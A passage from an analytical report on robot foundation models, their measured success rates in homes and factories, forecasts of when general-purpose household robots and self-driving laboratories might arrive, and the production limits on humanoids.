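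The napkin result is impressive because the robot worked for 24 hours without help, but the claim that it reached 60% of human speed looks generous. It folded a little over 850 napkins, or one every 100 seconds. For the claim to hold, a person would need a full minute per napkin, which is believable only for an elaborate fold. A later DYNA model folded about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds.

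Laundry was also one of the two household tasks with evidence that robots' skills transferred to unfamiliar settings. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, and DYNA's robots folded clothes in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. But DYNA's paying customers sent it only towels and napkins.

### From camera images to movements

Every leading company that Rivière and Denain found working on the hardest tasks used a robot foundation model, a network trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on many tasks. The most common type is the vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as a program that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot arm movements.

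Suppose someone tells a robot to "put the cup in the sink". Software divides the camera image into small patches and converts the patches, the words and the current angles of the robot's joints into lists of numbers. A neural network combines these and produces a short series of motor commands, often covering a second or less. The robot carries out some of the commands, its cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. No separate program recognises the cup, plans a path to it or calculates a grip. During training, the network receives camera images from a recorded demonstration and outputs a movement. The training software then adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring that movement closer to what the demonstrator did.

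Some models control more than an arm. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that connects every sensor on a humanoid, including touch sensors, to every motor in its body. A lower-level controller handles balance and posture. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

Companies disagree about which broad data to train robots on. Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence start from networks already trained on images and text, 1X starts from one that generates video, and Skild AI relies on simulations of many different robot bodies. All of them assume that broad training works better than training a new model for each job. The Toyota Research Institute tested that assumption in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the broadly trained model did at least as well as single-task models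 on nearly every task.

### From 64% to 99%

The biggest advance in reliability after the survey came from Generalist AI's GEN-1 model, which appeared in April 2026. The company compared it with GEN-0, its model from five months earlier, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no broad training.

| Task | No broad training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
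| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist AI advertises an average rise from 64% to 99%, and these three tasks alone are enough to produce that average. The company chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that some others it tried did not reach 99%.

It also filmed GEN-1 working for long stretches without help. The robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, folded more than 200 boxes and folded 86 T-shirts. The block run is strong evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails on average once in 500 attempts would have less than a 3% chance of getting that far. The T-shirt run is weaker evidence, because a robot with a true success rate of 97% would fold 86 in a row about 7% of the time, and a company can film several runs and publish the best.

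GEN-1 is also faster, folding a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0. Generalist AI attributes part of this to practice, which let the robot become faster than the people who demonstrated the job. But the company compared its robots with other robots, not with experienced packers, and it gave no success rates for unfamiliar rooms or objects. The 99% success rate therefore applies to a practised job at a familiar workstation, which is still valuable to a factory.

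The next version, GEN-1.5, addresses a different weakness, the need to retrain the model for every job. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports that it can attempt a new task after one demonstration of three to twelve seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second short-term input, and the model's weights don't change. This worked 59% of the time across ten simple tasks. Ten rounds of training on five minutes of data raised the success rate to 83%.

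The demonstration can come from a person wearing handheld grippers, according to IoT Tech News, or from the robot's own earlier attempt. Generalist AI isn't sure why the method works. One of its two hypotheses is that physical work is full of repeated cycles, and a model trained on enough of it learns to spot and continue them, much as a language model continues a pattern in text.

### Thirty rented homes

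Figure ran the most informative test of transfer so far, trying out its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and publishing the results in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of their trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

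Figure tested its robot in rented homes where the company had collected no data beforehand, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service. The robot had three jobs: tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. To pass the first, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It got no credit for doing part of a job, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for those jobs.

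Under rules like these, a 56% success rate implies fairly good handling. If the robot tidied all 14 toys in 56% of attempts, and each toy was an independent step, it must have succeeded with each toy about 96% of the time.

The robot had trained on all three jobs in other places, and only the homes and objects were new. Figure calls the result "zero-shot", which suggests that the jobs were new too. A robot that can make any bed is useful, but this test doesn't show how it would handle a job it hadn't been taught.

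The comparison with 9% is better controlled than most in robotics, because both models had the same design and the same recordings of the three jobs, and only one had the broad training on human behaviour. However, the weaker model started from random numbers. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had started from a network trained on images and text, and would have been a stronger baseline. The human recordings clearly helped, but training on pictures and text from the web might have produced part of the gain.

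Robots did much worse at housework in Stanford's annual AI Index, which found that they fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) itself says that AI's move into physical spaces is still at an early stage. These results don't show that success rose from 12% to 56% between April and September, because Figure chose the three jobs it tested and had trained its robot for them.

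### On the production line

Google DeepMind released two robot models in the second half of 2026. Its *Gemini Robotics 2* claims that the first could do tasks it had not trained on, and that engineers could adapt it to any two-armed robot in a few hours. The company's own charts, which Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reproduces, show that the model performed unevenly with many-fingered hands. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, probably because it had to line up the thread first. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%.

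In November, Google DeepMind released what *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, with work done 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a 100% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 40%. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives absolute success rates for some tasks, which rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for brushing rubbish into a dustpan.

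The new model also worked on car production lines. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, took loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time.

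A working production line is a harder setting than a laboratory, so this result is stronger evidence than another demonstration video. But Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. A 4% failure rate is also about 40 times that of the warehouse systems already in commercial use, if those systems reach the upper estimate of 99.9% reliability.

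Physical Intelligence lets customers adapt its models themselves. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets companies upload recordings, train a model and run it over the internet. In Utah, a customer's wheel loader scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial job with no operator inside. The start-up Almond needed four days of work with the service to get a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of parts for more robots of the same design.

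The announcement includes no success rates, so the examples show what customers are trying, but not how well it works. They also show how much human work is still needed. To deal with an inside-out garment or an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop, developers had to collect demonstrations, train the model, watch it fail and decide what to record next.

### Language models at the controls

A language model controls a robot by writing short programs. It looks at camera images, writes a program to move the arms or legs, runs it, checks the result and writes another. It can reason about the job at length, but unlike a vision-language-action model, it can't react many times a second.

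Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the clearest test of this ability. The firm, which does not make robots, gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It set ten tasks, each with a definite condition for success. Making coffee, for example, required getting at least 150 millilitres of water through the filter and spilling no more than 5%. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

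OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked to its goal every time. If those walks all counted as successes, these four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. The models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

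The models worked out the melody and the sum but couldn't load a dishwasher, a pattern Moravec might have recognised. A second simulated test, RoboColiseum, had a similar result with slightly older models. According to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, language models beat dedicated robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but all four in the test lost to a dedicated program at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

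At one point in that test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. When the testers told it to grip the handles, it picked the pot up with both hands. It evidently had enough control to do the job but had not worked out where to put its hands. The average time per task also rose from 32 minutes to 58 when the testers stopped telling the system how far its movements had strayed from the intended ones.

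The two approaches can work together. In tests published in July 2026, Anthropic had language models supervise a specialised vision-language-action model and veto movements that looked likely to fail. The combination did slightly worse than the specialised model on its own, because the supervisor sometimes intervened unnecessarily. But the best supervisors had closed most of that gap, and they helped with jobs the specialised model couldn't do alone. Google DeepMind divided the work similarly at Mercedes-Benz.

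Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes much more dramatic progress. Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, combines results from many tests into one index. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and second on it, ahead of every model designed for robots. On five tests that the firm has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026.

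A system ranks high in this index if it usually outscores its rivals, even if it doesn't finish the job. On one set of real robots, the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. Most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart, so it is too early to call it a trend. Models built specifically for robots are still improving at their earlier, slower pace.

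The cause of the jump is uncertain. Models that write better code generally control robots better, but the two leaders control robots far better than their coding scores predict. Playground suspects that the laboratories have started training their general models on robot control, though it can't confirm this from public results. If it is right, robots will benefit directly from the large sums that companies spend on language models, and progress in robotics and in language will be harder to forecast separately.

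### Is GEN-1 comparable to GPT-3?

Generalist AI compares GEN-1 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-2 had shown that one network could learn many tasks, but it had little commercial use. GPT-3 was good enough to sell for a few jobs, such as writing advertisements. Each later generation could do more, and Generalist AI expects the same of robots.

The comparison with GPT-3 fits the sudden gain in usefulness on simple tasks, but GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a written instruction or a few examples. GEN-1 needed an hour of robot data and more training for each new task, which is how developers adapted language models before GPT-3. GEN-1.5 is a closer match because it learns from an example without retraining. Its 59% on simple tasks is roughly as unreliable as what GPT-3's users tolerated, although they could discard a bad draft more easily than a robot's user can recover from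 a botched physical job.

Brooks's rule is that each additional nine of reliability takes a decade, which would make progress beyond 99% slow. GEN-1 cut the failure rate from GEN-0's 36% to 1% in five months, but that was easier than going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, and no company has yet published comparable evidence of a general-purpose model doing that across a range of jobs.

Sceptical roboticists have also been wrong recently. Benjie Holson designed the public challenge of household tasks on which Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about half the time. He chose tasks he thought would require a sense of touch, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter. The robots did them with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and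 vision could do.

Few outsiders can check a company's reported test results, because robot tests need hardware or a good simulator. Shared leaderboards help, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the robotics blog itcanthink, describes one that relied on volunteers to judge pairs of robot programs. Some teams undermined it by signing up as judges but often leaving their assigned evaluations unfinished.

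### Which grades should change?

Few of the 14 grades from February should change. The strongest case for a change is laundry, which would make more sense as two tasks. Folding towels and napkins for paying clients already fits the definition of a pilot deployment. Folding mixed clothing should stay at "validated in lab", because GEN-1's run of T-shirts showed greater reliability on an item that robots could already fold.

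Bedroom tidying is close to a higher grade. Helix 2.5 made beds in unfamiliar homes, and Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom together in two minutes. But one successful sequence doesn't establish a success rate, and in the 30 unfamiliar homes, Figure set out the objects itself and no resident depended on the outcome. A pilot would need real households and a success rate above 56%.

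Kitchen cleaning should also stay where it is. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row and closing a drawer with its hip. Figure did not say how often the robot failed or how many attempts the film took. Robots have now tried closing the bag when taking out the rubbish, which none had shown in February, but at 44% this step is far from dependable.

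The grade for inserting small objects depends on handling unfamiliar ones, which GEN-1's task of packing phones doesn't test, despite its 99% success rate. The cooking task requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. GEN-1.5 makes this look more achievable, although cooking pasta is much harder than a movement that takes twelve seconds to demonstrate. Nothing published since February brings robots much closer to assembling furniture.

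The list did not include sorting car parts into the order an assembly line needs them. After the trial at Mercedes-Benz, this task would probably rank just below a pilot. Figures for the number of attempts and the speed of the line could justify a higher rank.

The survey's remark that companies rarely demonstrate transfer needs more revision than any single grade. Figure has now measured transfer to new homes under strict rules, and Generalist AI has measured transfer to new tasks from one example. Both companies' robots succeeded a little under 60% of the time, compared with 99% for GEN-1 on jobs it had trained for.

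## When should general-purpose robots be expected?

A general-purpose robot can do many different jobs in places it hasn't seen before. Such robots will probably do a modest range of factory and warehouse work by about 2030. In homes, they will probably take until sometime in the 2030s, possibly the 2040s. The date for homes is so uncertain because nobody knows how fast robots' failure rates will fall in unfamiliar places, and the record of past forecasts gives reasons to expect either an earlier or a later date.

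### Forecasts still open

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | Humanoids match human-level ability "this year" | Sells chips for robots |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2026 | Tesla delivers its Optimus humanoid to other companies around the end of 2027 | Sells robots |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Robot hands in real use stay far worse than human hands beyond 2036 | Sells wheeled robots |
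| Machine-learning researchers | 2023 | Wiring a new house is more than ten years away | Few of them build robots |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2025 | Driverless cars give 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 | Varies by member |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | More than a billion humanoids in use by 2050 | Serves investors |
| Bank of America | 2025 | Three billion humanoids by 2060 | Serves investors |

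Huang's forecast has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly fail. TechSpot (2026) points out that Nvidia's success depends heavily on progress in robotics. Goldman (2026), in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*, reports a vaguer claim that is harder to score. Huang said in early 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner, and a year later that it was "nearly here".

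Musk's date has slipped before. In July 2024 he hoped to be making Optimus in high volume for other companies in 2026. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the robot's hands, AI and durability still need work. Tesla has begun early production on a line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk expects reaching that rate to take at least another year. The company disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus in its October results, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

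Brooks wrote that the dexterity of robots in real use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He gave no measurable threshold for "pathetic", and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly by 2036, so a robot could become quite useful without proving him wrong. He has more experience selling humanoids than most of the people he criticises, since his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories between 2012 and 2018.

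The banks' projections imply slower growth than the industry has now, even though they look extravagant. If a robot lasts ten years, keeping a billion in use takes 100 million new ones a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. To reach 100 million a year by 2050, output would have to double between twelve and thirteen times, or about once every two years. Recently it has doubled every six months. The projections therefore depend much more on whether robots become useful enough to sell than on whether factories can build them.

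Forecasts of the most distant dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median was 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks. Perhaps the word "occupation" made them think of physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

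The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, was forecasting navigation rather than manipulation. Its forecast that self-driving cars will reach a 20% share of ride-hailing is still bold, because their share was about 0.3% at the end of 2024.

Most forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, have no product to sell, but only a few answer each robotics question. In December 2026, 16 people estimated that robots would be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. In June, 19 people answering Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* estimated August 2030.

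An older question on Metaculus (2024) concerns a reliable, general household robot. In October 2025, its 53 forecasters also gave August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The estimate for a robot that can change a nappy was July 2041, so the forecasters evidently thought a household robot could be reliable and general without being able to do this.

These forecasts can change quickly. Metaculus' forecast for *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video cost under $20,000?* rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Many robots already cost less than that, so the answer depends mainly on what counts as general-purpose and as learning from video.

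### Adding a delay

The simplest way to use the record is to assume that robots will be late again. Two of the driverless-car promises have come true. Sergey Brin promised his within five years and it took eight, or 1.6 times as long. General Motors promised its within two years and it took five, or 2.5 times as long. In October 2026, Musk's date for Optimus was 14 months away. Multiplying those 14 months by 1.6 gives August 2028, and multiplying them by 2.5 gives September 2029. Even these dates are probably too early, because the other four promises still haven't come true and would give larger multiples.

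The rule works much less well for forecasters who aren't selling anything. In 2022, researchers added six years to their forecast for the running race, which made it less accurate.

A long history of missed predictions shows that the old methods were inadequate, but it can't be used to predict when somebody will find a better one. By 2016, predictions of good machine translation had a record at least as poor as predictions of household robots. Adding ten years to the 2016 forecasts of when AI would write essays and do mathematics because of that record would have made them less accurate.

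It is therefore reasonable to add a delay to an executive's delivery date. Adding one to a Metaculus forecast or a survey of researchers risks adjusting twice for the same thing, because those forecasters also know what happened with driverless cars.

### Shortening the estimate

Forecasts could instead be corrected toward earlier dates, because experts underestimated progress once models began to learn from broad data. Machines matched the best Putnam entrants in about 28% of the time that experts had forecast in 2016. Robots now learn from broad data too. If that works, many chores could become feasible together, as essays, code and translation did, and forecasts made one chore at a time would again predict dates that are too late.

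Some recent robot results point that way, including Generalist AI's gains on practised jobs and the quick success at Benjie Holson's household challenge.

But robots still lack what helped language models improve so sharply at mathematics, which was ready-made data and practice that is easy to run and check. Forecasters have also revised their views since ChatGPT appeared, and by 2025 some of them were expecting too much of language models. They may therefore no longer be making the mistake made in 2016, in which case it isn't a reason to shorten a forecast made in 2026.

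In October 2025, the Metaculus date for a household robot was a little under seven years away. Shortening that wait by as much as the Putnam forecast needed gives late 2027, and lengthening it by as much as Brin's promise needed gives late 2036. These corrections leave a range about as wide as the forecasters' own.

### Could language models leapfrog the robot companies?

Shortening the timeline would be better justified if there were a specific way for progress in language models to improve robots. Amelia Michael proposed several in an August 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. Many robots contain small language-and-vision models, such as a three-billion-parameter one from Physical Intelligence and a seven-billion-parameter one from Figure. These models can already recognise a mug and understand an instruction, so a more capable one doesn't make the arm move better. This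 is why new releases from the leading AI laboratories have seldom improved robots much.

Michael thinks that could change abruptly once the strongest general models pass some threshold of ability. These models might control robots directly, but a walking humanoid needs corrections hundreds or thousands of times a second, which is far too fast for them now. More plausibly, they would make the larger decisions while a smaller, faster model controlled the movements.

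They might also change how companies train robots, in three ways:

- They could write much more realistic simulators, including better models of friction, so that a robot's practice in simulation carried over to real objects.
- They could work out the missing movements and forces in existing video, which would turn an enormous archive into usable training data.
- They could invent training methods that need far less data.

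None of these would necessarily require much new data from real robots. A robot company could, in principle, use a newly released model to build a simulator and train a highly capable robot soon afterwards. Someone extrapolating from the growth of robot datasets would not have predicted this.

Michael gives two reasons for doubt. First, robots may need data that people can collect only by slow, boring means such as teleoperation. AI coding programs were already very useful in neighbouring fields but had not dramatically accelerated robotics, which may support this view. Second, the present approach may produce human-level robots before general models become good enough to matter.

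The evidence since August supports one part of the argument: general language models recently took the lead in Playground's ranking, which suggests that they could direct robots, though slowly. There is much less evidence for the routes that would matter most for hands. Simulating a pillowcase accurately requires numbers describing how its fabric slides and folds, and reasoning can supply them only if they can be inferred from existing data.

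### Trends in driving and in software

It would help to know how fast robots are improving compared with language models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares rates of improvement across several fields. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Over five years, doubling every 20 months multiplies a horizon by eight, while doubling every four months multiplies it by about 33,000.

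The driving figure comes from how long the software runs before a person has to take over. If these interventions happen at a steady rate, on average every T hours, the chance of driving for t hours without one is e^(−t/T). That chance falls to one half at t = T × ln 2, or about 0.69T, so a car that needs help every ten hours on average has a horizon of about seven hours.

The data come from Tesla owners who reported their own drives and may have used the software mainly where they expected it to work. METR thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't measure Waymo's trend because the company doesn't publish the necessary data. The 20-month figure therefore applies only to Tesla's approach.

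For manipulation, the comparison gives no trend. Its appendix mentions RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with human times taken from the length of the demonstrations, but the text has no conclusions about them. A time horizon may also be a poor measure of manipulation skill. It makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, and METR left video understanding out of its main results because this wasn't true for video tasks. Turning a key, which takes a person about a second, has been harder for robots than carrying boxes for an hour.

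The comparison does show that progress in a physical task can be exponential and still slow. It is also a reason not to assume that physical tasks will progress at the rate seen in software. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

The doubling times determine how long each gain in reliability takes. Going from 99% to 99.9% means failing a tenth as often, which takes 3.3 doublings of the time between failures. That would take five and a half years at Tesla's pace, or about 13 months if the time between failures doubled every four months. Brooks's rule of a decade for each extra nine corresponds to a doubling time of three years.

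### Factories, gears and batteries

Even if the software worked tomorrow, manufacturers would still need time to build the robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant could take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require the floor space of about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers. That is a lot of construction, but the car industry has done much more.

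The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The simple humanoid in the estimate needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoids use the entire supply.

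Tesla's line alone is designed for twice that number. Tesla is developing custom gears, which might ease the shortage, but Lambert reports that the company is still concerned about their reliability. Better hands would make the shortage worse, because a hand with many motors could triple the number of reducers in each robot. The industry may therefore have to choose for a while between making robots more skilful and making more of them.

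Battery supply is much less of a constraint. The world produces about two billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and ten million humanoids with two kilowatt-hours each would use 1% of that. How long a humanoid can run on a charge is a bigger problem. Brooks complained in January 2026 that humanoids ran for minutes rather than hours and couldn't recharge themselves. The second complaint was already a little out of date, since the Chinese company UBTech had shown a humanoid changing its own battery in 2025.

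Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and say that more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. They compared this with wartime production, such as American synthetic rubber, which took four years to grow from almost nothing to a large industry even with government funding.

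Extending the recent doubling time would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, because there are still very few humanoids and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

These limits rule out some forecasts. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than the whole world would plausibly be making per year by the end of 2030, even if demand had suddenly jumped three years earlier.

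### When robots build robots

Those estimates leave out robots that help to build more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tries to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows slowly partly because new factories need workers, whereas an automated economy could also manufacture the robots to staff its factories.

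Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated a similar rate in 2025. They also described an earlier stage, before robots replace human workers, in which AI systems direct those workers. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

Both analyses assume that the difficult part is already solved. Binder assumes AI that can do all the mental work people do, and argues that it could also operate robots. His best evidence is that people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the late 1940s, including handling radioactive material and performing surgery. This shows that hardware can do a good deal under a competent controller. But the language models of 2026 can prove theorems and still can't load a washing machine, so AI could plausibly do nearly every office job some years before it could do a cleaner's.

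Binder expects production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years. Denain and Rivière think a smaller increase is more likely, mainly because they assume ordinary human engineers and managers will be doing the work.

His cost calculation is also too favourable for present robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A fifth of a person's speed is more typical of the robots in Epoch AI's February survey. At that speed, a robot working 20 hours a day saves $120 a day and pays for itself in 250 days. That would still be an excellent investment if the robot needed no supervision and lasted more than eight months. Musk says durability is one of the problems Tesla hasn't solved.

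### A forecast in four parts

Software, reliability, production and adoption advance at different speeds, so a forecaster can estimate each separately instead of adjusting a single date for past mistakes. For example, a forecaster could use these estimates to predict when a million households will have a robot that does ten common chores without a remote operator.

The estimate starts from Figure's 56% success rate at three chores in unfamiliar homes. The software stage ends when a robot succeeds as often at all ten chores. The reliability stage ends when it succeeds 99% of the time, which means halving the failure rate about five and a half times, from 44% to 1%. The fast case uses METR's figure for the pace of progress in software, the slow case uses METR's figure for Tesla's driving, and the middle case is a guess between them.

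| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: ten chores at 56% | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Time for failures to halve | 4 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Reliability: from 56% to 99% | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Reliable robot exists | Late 2029 | Mid-2033 | Early 2040 |
| Production of a million | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Adoption by a million homes | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
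| A million homes have one | Late 2032 | Mid-2037 | Early 2046 |

Production and adoption happen at the same time, so only the longer of the two adds to the total. Production takes longest in the fast case, because factories and gear makers would have had the least time to expand. In the other two cases, adoption takes at least as long as production, so speeding up production wouldn't bring the date forward.

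Adoption is the least certain part of the timeline. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* recalls seeing small wheeled robots deliver lunch at a university and writing that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them was far bigger but the robots still weren't widespread, possibly because of repairs and thin profits.

A humanoid in a home also has to be safe when it falls. Holson told Scientific American that a robot has to move a leg very fast and hard to catch itself, which is dangerous for anybody nearby, and that a wheeled base would be a much easier way to make it safe. Brooks expects successful robots to have wheels but still be called "humanoids", just as people still say "self-driving car" even though the product has changed.

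The date depends most on how fast reliability improves. Halving failures every 20 months instead of every ten would move the middle date from 2037 to early 2042. Repeating Figure's test after a year would help tell the cases apart, since the failure rate would be about 5% in the fast case, 19% in the middle one and 29% in the slow one. Reliability may not improve this steadily. Progress on driverless cars slowed when only rare problems were left, while one of Michael's routes could cut years from both the software and the reliability stages. Companies could also sell robots earlier by having people assist the robots remotely, as Waymo does with its cars.

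Factories can avoid much of this. A manufacturer can keep the workstation the same, train the robot for an hour on each job and keep people out of its way. Robots have already reached 99% success rates on a few jobs under such conditions, so the remaining work is mostly to add more jobs and make the robots faster and more durable. Even in the slow case, factories could have tens of thousands of useful robots by 2030, though many will probably have wheels and two-fingered grippers.

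## How soon can laboratories run without human hands?

A few laboratories already run for weeks while people do little except load supplies, clean parts and fix faults. A laboratory that repeats one type of experiment could plausibly go a month without even that help by about 2030. A laboratory that can do any experiment a scientist thinks of would need robots nearly as versatile as a household robot, so it probably won't exist until well into the 2030s.

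Researchers call a laboratory self-driving if software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Such a laboratory combines reasoning, which AI developed sooner than forecasters expected, with physical handling, which has taken longer than they predicted.

### Thinking, handling and waiting

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, name two bottlenecks in research: the physical handling of materials, and the intelligence needed to plan and interpret experiments. Many experiments also involve waiting that neither intelligence nor skilled handling can shorten much. A biologist testing which nutrients make a yeast grow fastest, for example, has to wait for the yeast to grow.

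| Step | Example | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Which nutrients matter for this yeast? | Thinking |
| Design the experiment | List 300 mixtures to try | Thinking |
| Prepare samples | Measure each mixture into a small well and add yeast | Handling |
| Run | Keep the wells warm overnight | Waiting |
| Measure | Carry the wells to an instrument that reads how cloudy they are | Handling |
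| Interpret | Decide which differences are real and what to try next | Thinking |
| Clean and repair | Refill bottles, wash parts, free a jammed lid | Handling |

The thinking steps suit a language model because their inputs and outputs are text, numbers and code. Preparing and measuring samples requires physical handling, but the motions are the same every time. Cleaning and repair are the most like housework because equipment rarely jams in exactly the same way twice.

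### Why a laboratory is easier than a kitchen

Laboratory engineers can arrange the room to suit the robot, as warehouse owners can, but they can also choose the objects it handles. Biologists use plastic plates with standard outer dimensions, often with 96 or 384 wells, so an arm that can pick up one plate can pick up all of them. At the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, each instrument sits on a cart with its own robot arm, and a track carries plates between the carts. Unlike a kitchen robot, these arms never have to work out how to hold an unfamiliar object, because they move standard plates between known positions.

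Engineers can also avoid difficult contact. One of Ginkgo's dispensers uses sound to move droplets from one plate to another without touching the liquid.

Mistakes also matter less in a laboratory than in housework. A plate of samples is still useful if one well is bad, whereas a robot that breaks a glass while emptying the dishwasher has failed at the task. Ginkgo's machines made each mixture four times on the same plate, so a single dispensing error would usually make one result differ from the other three.

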